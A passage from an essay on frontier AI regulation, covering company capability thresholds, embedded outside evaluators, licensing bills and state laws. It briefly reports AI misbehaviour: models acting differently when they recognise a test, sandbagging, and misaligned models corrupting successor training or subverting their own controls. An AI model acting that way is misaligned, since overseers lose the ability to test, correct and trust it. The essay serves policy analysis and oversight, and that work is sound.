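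A model can improve between one round of tests and the next, so the trigger needs a safety margin. Anthropic's 2023 policy was a capability rule, but it measured this margin in "effective compute", which is raw compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. The alarm was meant to go off while a model was still at least a factor of six short of a dangerous one. If testers return at every fourfold increase, a model that only just avoided the alarm last time will still be a factor of 1.5 short (6 ÷ 4) when they test it again. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise buffer, and asked for informal estimates instead.

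Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the decision. They report it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already create much of the same risk, the board and the trust have to approve it. The 2024 revision also moved the burden of proof to staff, who had to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold, so doubt counted in favour of stronger safeguards.

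The safeguards for this threshold include classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen questions and answers), controls on which trusted users may bypass them, rewards for outsiders who find ways around them, and protection of the model's weights against theft. Anthropic also aimed to develop an internal method that finds as many ways around its weapons classifiers as all the outsiders seeking these rewards combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October.

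OpenAI hit a trigger of this type in August 2026. After a few days of internal tests on Astra, an unreleased model, and expert assessments, the company decided that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities", as it announced the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). As at Anthropic, doubt about whether the model was dangerous was enough to set off the trigger. A compute rule could have covered Astra earlier, but it would not have identified hacking as the concern. The weak point was the response after the trigger. When the framework came out, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that OpenAI had not yet worked out what to do about a Critical model.

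### Which dangers get a threshold

The three companies agree on weapons and on automated AI research, and on less than one might expect beyond that.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Two thresholds, for known and new weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattack | No threshold of its own | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes, in one domain with misalignment |
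| Models that pursue unintended aims | Yes, for models in high-stakes settings | Related topics under research | Yes |
| Persuasion and manipulation | No | Handled by other policies | Yes, added in September 2025 |

The gap in Anthropic's column is odd, since hacking is what set off OpenAI's trigger. A company may well restrict its models' hacking abilities anyway, but outsiders can't tell from its framework when it must.

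Slow social harms, concentration of power, and faults that arise between interacting systems usually get no threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz gives a plausible reason in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. As he reads OpenAI's framework, a danger qualifies only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. If millions of people gradually stop checking what a chatbot tells them, the harm may be large, but a test could not have caught it on any particular day.

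Capability tests are poorly suited to the risk of concentrated power, which depends on who controls a model. The same system could be harmless if a thousand firms had it and alarming if only one government did. Anthropic partly addresses this risk. It gives "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power" as one reason for its threshold on automated research, and it recommends that developers past that threshold restrict their own staff, "up to and including the company's CEO".

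Testers miss faults that arise between systems because they examine one model at a time. Two negotiating agents might each behave well alone but badly together. An attacker might also split a job among several models, none of which could do the whole job alone.

Companies can fairly answer that these frameworks are only for catastrophes and that other policies cover the rest. OpenAI, for example, restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning, and Anthropic has a usage policy and a research programme on social effects. But these other policies rarely set a point at which the company must hold a model back.

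### What the trigger assumes

A capability trigger uses test results as a proxy for what a model can do, and the tests can be run before release. Anthropic's risk reports, due every three to six months, cover its public models and any internal models it thinks pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

When a model crosses a threshold, its developer may have to do anything from writing a better argument to holding the model back. Anthropic promises in advance to delay development only in a few situations, such as when it has a clear lead over rivals, but it can choose to pause at any time. At the end of November 2026, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

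Capability tests protect people only if someone can list the dangers in advance. People have done this fairly well for weapons and hacking, which existed long before AI. But the case for compute thresholds rests partly on abilities that nobody predicted, and a test for a known danger will not find those. OpenAI partly addresses this with a list of topics it is still researching, including long-range autonomy, self-replication, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

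A trigger also assumes that the danger sits in the model. This is roughly true of weapons knowledge, though Amodei (2026) points out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that even misuse depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. It is much less true of automated AI research. Anthropic counts its threshold for automated research as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly has much to do with it. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold. That speed depends on the whole company, so nobody can measure it by testing one model.

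On 9 November 2026, Anthropic wrote in the documentation for its new Claude Mythos 5.2 model that it believed, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. The next day, it told the US securities regulator that the company as a whole had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) observes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true. But Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted risk report only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, so it is unclear whether a finding about the company's pace would trigger this requirement.

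Capability tests also depend on the danger showing up when a model is tested. No single test result led to the finding of 10 November. Anthropic had already warned in February that ruling out its earlier threshold for AI research was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), thought it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this may happen more often than the company believes.

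Finally, the danger has to become serious at a level of ability that people can recognise. Most abilities improve gradually, so a threshold has to be set somewhere along a continuum. A weapons threshold has some factual basis, since an amateur either can or cannot finish making the weapon. A threshold for AI research has less, and Anthropic concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July wording, the threshold is not met if AI does much of the research but the overall pace of progress holds steady.

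### Who does the measuring

Under all three frameworks, the developer chooses the tests, runs most of them and decides what the results mean. It knows the model best but also has the most to lose from a bad result. Government institutes are an obvious check on developers, because their staff can use classified knowledge of weapons and have no product to sell. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models, but by agreement with their developers.

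Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, since a misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company before release, for instance by corrupting the training of its successor. Apollo, a safety research organisation, also believes that much of the risk depends on a company's monitoring and on how its staff respond to warning signs. If so, evaluators need to examine the company as well as the model.

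Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. It said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it did so because it could not publish all its safety evidence, as some would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions.

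In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the speed-up. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. When the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, declined to supply the full report and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. The public therefore has the judgment of a well-placed outsider, which is much better than the company's word, but cannot check most of the reasons for it.

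OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the programme looked much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and it may publicly explain the limits it worked under.

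The nonprofit research lab Transluce published its terms in more detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six weeks, from early December, with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' unedited reasoning, selected alignment tests and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. OpenAI approves which staff take part, decides on requests for more access, and may ask Transluce to cut non-public information from its report. Transluce may reveal which requests OpenAI refused and whether the cuts affected its conclusions.

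Funding also complicates evaluators' independence. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, but said when it announced the deal that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

The strictest limit on Transluce is that it may study models OpenAI has not released but may not publish results about them. Its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI's rule on Critical models applies during development, before any release, so the public will learn nothing from the Transluce pilot about models at that stage.

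## The case for licensing: no release without approval

When a capability test gives an unclear result, the developer decides what to do about it. OpenAI treated its doubts about Astra as a reason for caution, but another company could ignore the same doubts. Licensing takes that choice away from the developer, and the model can't be released while the evidence is unclear.

In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities, with power to revoke licences. Two months later, Markus Anderljung and colleagues (2023) made a fuller argument in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They pointed out that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model after its release, and that models spread quickly once published or stolen. They wanted safety standards, registration of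 developers and a regulator able to enforce both, and more tentatively suggested licensing as one way to enforce the standards.

The idea then lost support in Washington. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the foreign-policy think tank CSIS, describes OpenAI's open support for licensing in 2023 and the federal government's later opposition to even the states' milder rules. A few legislators kept pursuing the idea. In December 2024, Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced *S. 5616* (2024), which would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models.

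### Who pays for doubt

Some releases cannot be undone. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and no later order will get the copies back. A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but a user who has already learned from it how to make a weapon keeps that knowledge.

Reviewing a model before release is worthwhile if the harm the review prevents, on average, exceeds the cost of the delay. That average is p × q × H, where p is the chance that the model is dangerous, q is the chance that the review would catch the danger, and H is the harm if a dangerous model gets out. Suppose, with invented figures, that p is 1%, q is 50%, H is $500 billion, and a two-month delay costs $1 billion a month. The review prevents 0.01 × 0.5 × $500 billion = $2.5 billion of harm and costs $2 billion, so it is just worthwhile. If officials could withdraw a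 dangerous model after a tenth of the harm, the review would prevent only $0.25 billion, and they should let the company release first. The review would also not be worth the delay if it caught only one dangerous model in ten, since it would then prevent $0.5 billion. The case for licensing therefore depends on a harm that officials cannot stop in time and a review good enough to detect the danger.

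Licensing requires the developer to supply the evidence, which makes sense because the developer knows far more about its model than any official does. A licence also binds every company in the country at once, which removes Anthropic's reason for not committing alone to industry-wide safeguards, at least with respect to domestic rivals.

### Medicines and reactors

American drug law shifted the burden of proof to companies in two steps. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred people, so Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raised no objection within 60 days, the company could start selling. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress required companies to prove that a new drug worked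 and to get the agency's explicit approval before selling it.

The FDA approves a specific substance, made by a specific process, for specific conditions. The usual test is a controlled trial, in which researchers give some patients the drug and others a comparison, then compare the outcomes. The FDA does not run these trials, but its reviewers judge the company's data, with a target of about ten months for an ordinary application. Oversight starts long before sale, since a company must send the agency its plans and wait 30 days before first giving a new drug to a volunteer.

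A nuclear operating licence covers a particular reactor at a particular site. The applicant must calculate what would happen in specified accidents, such as a break in the largest cooling pipe, and show that emergency cooling would keep the metal around the fuel below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission employs engineers who can check that calculation and stations inspectors at working plants. A plant also needs the commission's approval before construction, when the hazard does not yet exist.

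Both systems assume a defined product, an agreed test and a regulator able to judge the result, and AI is short of all three. A model has no single purpose, and its developer can change what it does with further training, new tools or new instructions, so officials would have to decide which changes need new approval. Nobody has an equivalent of the 2,200°F limit, and Anthropic's framework names no tests.

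The two regulators also define "safe enough" differently. The FDA weighs a drug's risks against its benefits to patients, whereas a reactor must give the public adequate protection however useful its electricity is. A general-purpose model might bring almost any kind of benefit, from better software to new medicines, so under the drug standard a very useful model could be approved despite a risk that would disqualify a reactor.

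### What Washington already does

The United States now has something close to licensing, although its government rejects that term. The Trump administration's attitude changed markedly after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). On 2 June the president signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

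*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models*, from the Center for American Progress, traces the events that followed the order. A clause in the order disclaimed any authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model, and the public lost access to both. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told officials who the partners were. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. In early August the administration reportedly finished a framework for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, but it did not publish the text.

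The legal basis is weak. The Center for American Progress finds no explicit authority from Congress for any of this. Export controls let the Commerce Department restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. A service open to the whole internet cannot easily keep foreigners out, which is probably why these controls could also take a model off the American market. But they were not designed to judge whether a model is safe for Americans to use. The hold on GPT-5.6 rested only on a request, though OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

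Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 are the documented cases. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell which later models went through it or what their developers had to show. The Center for American Progress, a liberal advocacy group critical of this president, grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its main worry, which would apply to any president, is that an administration could secretly favour its friends, for instance by giving one political party early access to a new model before an election.

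A separate track relies on audits. On 29 September, AI executives signed a voluntary accord on frontier model safety with Trump, who had called AI safety warnings a "hoax" earlier that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Under the first deadlines, which Reuters reported on 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work a month before the standards exist. The timetable doesn't require an auditor's approval before a release.

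### Three bills

Congress has begun to write its own version. Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. In September, he had warned that developers were losing control of AI agents and that Congress had already failed to regulate social media (Schiff, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four co-sponsors from both parties (*Congress moves at tech pace*), and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal backing. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, developed from an outline that Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

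Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three bills for the newsletter Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table combines their comparison with the July text of FRONTIER, as Trahan's office describes it in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The revised bill may differ in some details.

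| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (July text) | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers coverage | Being an "advanced" AI model | Training with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties depend on revenue and AI spending | Being a "frontier" model |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations, which the largest developers must hire | Government evaluators inside the company |
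| Who decides | The new Commerce regulator | The Commerce Secretary | The Commerce Secretary; the department's AI testing centre sets limits on development |
| What officials can block | Any release they have not approved | Development, release or internal use that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Release of a model that seems unacceptably dangerous; growth in capabilities beyond set bounds |
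| Internal use | Approval applies to release | Large developers must report catastrophic risks from it; an emergency order can stop it | Testing comes before internal use |

Only MONITOR is a full licensing law. Hashim and colleagues think it would effectively formalize the administration's current practice. If so, it would at least give that practice a statutory basis, which export controls and private requests do not.

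Under FRONTIER, by contrast, officials must make the case for stopping a model. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, who can issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a new finding. If the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary has to justify the order. These are good protections against the favouritism that the Center for American Progress fears, but they also allow a developer to release a model if nobody can show that it poses an imminent risk.

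SAFE sits between the two. Developers would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary could block a release. The bill's most unusual clause would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully involved in development. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. They consider delay the draft's main weakness. The Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most other measures would start after 18 months, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027.

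The July text of FRONTIER barred states from adding certain duties. In September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report of a Senate draft that also restricted the states, combining a power to block models with a ban on state AI laws. By December, none of the three bills would override stronger state laws. None has passed, and Lau and colleagues note that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other safety bills in September.

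### The months before release

Under a rule that requires approval only for release, a model counts as safe for as long as its developer keeps it in-house. This is a strange assumption, since a misaligned model could do damage inside the company, and companies already keep their strongest models for internal use. Drug law and nuclear law aren't based on it. A similar rule for reactors would let a company build and run a plant for months and apply for a licence only when it wanted to sell electricity.

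Amodei's November plan would partly close this gap. He wants compulsory testing and audits, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait matters because it starts when a company wants to use its own model, even one it never plans to sell. Amodei opposes a general pause. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Washington was much milder than his plan, as Hashim (2026) complained in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*.

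A licensing law also has the weaknesses of the measure that determines which models it covers. The July text of FRONTIER sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, and its emergency powers apply only to models above that. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer operations, so if one of them proved dangerous, the Secretary could not use the bill's new powers to stop it. The regulator could raise the threshold to relieve small developers, but could not lower it to cover a dangerous model. MONITOR and SAFE cover "advanced" and "frontier" models, terms that can include a capable model however few operations it took, though someone has to judge which models qualify.

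MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on private verifiers to test the models. Under the July text, the largest developers would hire their own verifiers, and Congress's audit office would report every year on whether the verifiers remain independent of the industry. SAFE instead puts government staff inside the company, much as the nuclear regulator does at the plants it oversees.

An American licensing requirement also would not cover foreign developers. The Center for American Progress counts the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among those building frontier models. If either publishes a model's weights, Americans can download it even if an American rival has been refused a licence. This weakens the argument from irreversible harm, but only partly, because the models that most need examining are more capable than any already available.

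### Can a regulator judge?

Supporters of private verifiers admit that the science of testing AI is immature. An opinion piece, the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, asks why the government should not just pay CAISI to run the tests and answers that "the tests don't exist yet." Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that backs private verifiers, says in supporters' statements carried by Capitol Releases that AI is hard to measure and moves faster than law, so the answer is a competitive market of verifiers. Such a market is a reasonable way to develop tests, but that is a poor argument for trusting the first results, because private verifiers cannot run tests that do not exist either, and a company might shop around for a lenient verifier.

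A licensing agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing one proposal for checks before release, concluded that such a gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". If the law lets a developer go ahead once a deadline passes, an understaffed agency grants licences by failing to finish its reviews in time. Drug law had this defect until Congress removed it in 1962. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes a similar criticism of the July bill, which would create a new Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions and then require that office to write its main rules within 180 days.

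Licensing could improve the tests it relies on. The FDA did not have a mature science of controlled trials in 1938, and drug companies ran more and better trials largely because the 1962 law made them a condition of sale. An AI developer that cannot sell its model without convincing evidence would also have a strong reason to invent better tests. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that, with only about five frontier laboratories, assessment by the government could be faster and more independent than assessment by a new private industry.

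But that reply takes time to come true, and officials would have to decide cases in the meantime. Without an agreed test, they would use their discretion, and a court would have little to check a refusal against. The objections about knowledge and favouritism are therefore closely linked. The Center for American Progress itself wants Congress to let the executive restrict models temporarily, provided the government discloses its actions and the courts can review them. Published criteria would help more than either safeguard, since a judge could then compare the decision with the evidence.

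All three bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which is awkward because the department exists partly to promote American industry. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, because critics thought its promotional role had corrupted its regulation.

### Delay and incumbents

Delay is the drawback that developers mention most. In the best-documented American case, only 12 days passed between GPT-5.6's limited preview and its reported clearance. But if a review took ten months, the FDA's ordinary pace, a developer producing models as fast as Anthropic did internally in autumn 2026 would have replaced the model long before it was approved. Delay also has a safety downside, because a model that finds security holes can help defenders repair them.

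Officials can reduce these drawbacks by approving a model in stages. OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 let selected partners use the model before the public, much as a new drug is tested on a few volunteers before thousands of patients. With a model that is good at hacking, cyber defenders could get access first. Staged release does little for people with ordinary uses for the model, who still have to wait, and it gives the chosen partners a commercial advantage. Somebody has to choose the partners fairly, and at present the choice is not public.

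Critics also suspect that large companies want licences in order to keep small ones out. They suspected this of Altman's 2023 proposal, and Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". A hypothetical approval cost of $20 million would add 0.2% to the budget of a company that spends $10 billion on AI, but 20% to that of a company that spends $100 million.

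The July text of FRONTIER addresses this with tiers. A developer must hire a verifier only if it has gross revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. No start-up comes near that, so for now the burden falls on the incumbents. But exempting small companies from review makes sense only if their models are less dangerous, so using spending as the test means treating a firm's size as a measure of how dangerous its models are.

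## The case for regulating companies and uses instead of models

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a company's revenue and spending determine how heavy its duties are, but the training compute of its models still determines whether the Act applies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would base both on spending. Other scholars also oppose regulating individual models, but for a different reason. They think AI mostly becomes dangerous when people use it, whether in a hospital, a bank or a fraud, and that the law should regulate those uses.

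### Danger in the organisation

Ball and Ramakrishnan start from dangers that inspecting a model would not reveal. A company might guard an algorithmic secret so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models. It might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such sabotage. Models can also be dangerous in combination. Suppose a developer's strongest model is a very capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons, while a much weaker model at the same company has some. Each might pass its own tests, but someone who connected them would have a capable agent with the dangerous knowledge. Compute thresholds similarly miss a hundred small models working in parallel, because each one falls below the threshold.

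Some supporters of regulating companies compare AI developers to banks. Drug law can approve a pill because little the manufacturer does after the pill leaves the factory is likely to make it riskier. Financial law largely supervises the bank itself, since a bank's product can turn risky overnight if the bank's controls fail. An AI service with hundreds of millions of users is more like the bank's product. Its safety depends on what the developer does every week, because attackers keep finding new ways around its safeguards and the developer keeps changing it.

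As an illustration, they suggest a trigger that would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the last calendar year, or plans to in the current one. When they wrote, they counted five to ten American firms at the frontier. Because research and development spending includes experiments and abandoned runs, the trigger would have covered OpenAI throughout the move from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, even though GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller.

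In another respect, the trigger covers much less than a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a run that size costs about $70 million, so a company could pay for fourteen of them before spending $1 billion. Even after paying for staff and experiments, it could train a model above California's threshold and stay outside this rule.

A company-based rule avoids having to decide when a changed model becomes a new one. The European Commission uses its one-third test to decide this when one firm modifies another's model. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it has found in any model it is training, storing or using. It might also have to report between those dates, before any decision likely to raise capabilities greatly, whatever it calls that decision. This duty would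 cover the unreleased models in Anthropic's autumn charts without anyone having to classify them.

They are also wary of making dangerous capabilities the trigger for regulation. If a bad test result brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to run the test, and for now the public relies on developers to run it. They think the main job of an early law is to find out what the dangers are, so whether it applies should not depend on what those dangers turn out to be. This is a strong objection to using capability thresholds to decide whom a law covers, but a much weaker one to using them to decide what a company must do once the law requires it to test.

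### Evasion and small firms

A company could try to avoid a spending trigger by splitting in two. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators in banking and labour law can already treat such companies as one, and that a split would be hard to hide with so few firms at the frontier. They seem right about shell companies, but deciding which spending counts is harder. They criticise compute thresholds because somebody has to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the computation a model uses if it keeps learning after release. A spending trigger would require similar decisions. Officials would have to decide whether a chip that serves customers by day and trains models at night is a research expense, and whether a project aims at the broad, human-like abilities in the sample definition. But few companies may be near a threshold as high as $1 billion, so few of these decisions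 would change who is covered.

Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves raise a more serious objection. If dangerous abilities spread, firms that are well behind the frontier and spend far less than $1 billion might publish models that help somebody make a weapon. They admit they have no very good answer. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without other countries' cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan would invest heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, and they would still supervise the leading firms, whose newest systems pose dangers of their own.

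### Three state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies a model test and then a company test. According to the archived text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it starts training a model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

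Under the law, every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. It also may not mislead people about catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without human supervision, or a model that escapes control. Only large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report to the state, normally every three months, on their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

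The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same two tests with the same figures. New York's amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois's law takes effect the same day, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to the firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm calls the three laws a de facto national standard because developers of leading models will operate in all three states. The table below shows the main differences, though some details in the Illinois column come from a version of the bill from before final passage.

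| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration of large developers | None | Statement of ownership and contacts, renewed every two years, plus a share of the regulator's costs | Disclosure statement and fee |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Main state body | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |

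New York has put a financial regulator in charge, which fits the comparison with banks. The laws also cover many matters that concern the company rather than a model, including who has authority inside it, how it protects unreleased weights, and how its own staff use its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe this kind of hybrid, which uses a model-based trigger to impose duties on the whole company, as a sensible intermediate step.

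The duties still depend on the model, however. In California, the safety framework has to cover only the developer's "frontier models", and only those models need a release report. A company that has trained one model above 10^26 FLOP therefore has no specific duties to the state for another model below that threshold, whatever that model can do. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models were below it. If the state counts operations as Anthropic does, SB 53 probably did not require release reports for them, although the company publishes long ones anyway. Company-wide duties triggered by spending would cover such models too.

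### What revenue measures

New York replaced a spending test, the kind of measure Ball and Ramakrishnan chose, with a revenue test. The original RAISE Act called a developer large if it had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. It also covered smaller models trained on a larger model's output if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amendment adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It also removed the smaller models from the definition of a frontier model.

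California narrowed its bill in the same direction. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators responded to opponents' concerns by raising the bill's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropping a requirement for independent audits.

A revenue test can miss the company that regulators most need to cover. A laboratory that spends $2 billion of investors' money on training and sells nothing is not "large" in any of the three states, while a retailer with $10 billion in sales that trains one model above the compute threshold is. Coverage also lags behind revenue, so a company that starts selling in February 2027 and earns $600 million by December does not become large until January 2028.

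The revenue test is best defended as a way to identify companies that can afford the paperwork, rather than those whose models are dangerous. California's legislators said they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They also wrote in the law that models from such companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future, and that more legislation may then be necessary. The legislature therefore knew that revenue was a poor guide to danger and accepted that limitation for the time being, with a yearly review of the definitions.

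The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws. Companies design their own risk management and disclose it, and public bodies check the disclosures. A year after the law passed, the report still treated which companies to cover as a choice California had to make.

Illinois has the strictest checks. Its auditors may have no financial interest in the developer and must see unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the law. The earlier text also requires them to assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real power to carry out its safety policies. This comes close to a theory of risk based purely on the company, in which a model is dangerous partly because no one there can stop it.

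But the auditors confirm that a developer complied with standards it set for itself, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects that no American law requires those standards to be adequate, and says that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. An audit would not stop a company from lowering its standards and then meeting the lower ones, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

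A different design would give the industry common rules. Lawfare reported in 2026 that officials in the federal executive branch were considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI. Every frontier developer would have to be a member and follow its rules, but could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. Finance has used such bodies for decades. The organisation would stop each company from judging itself against its own standard, though critics expect the industry to capture it.

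### Why a team can be less safe than its members

The premise both camps share now has some experimental support. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to one AI agent and to a team of nine agents running on the same model, then compared how much weight each gave to safety.

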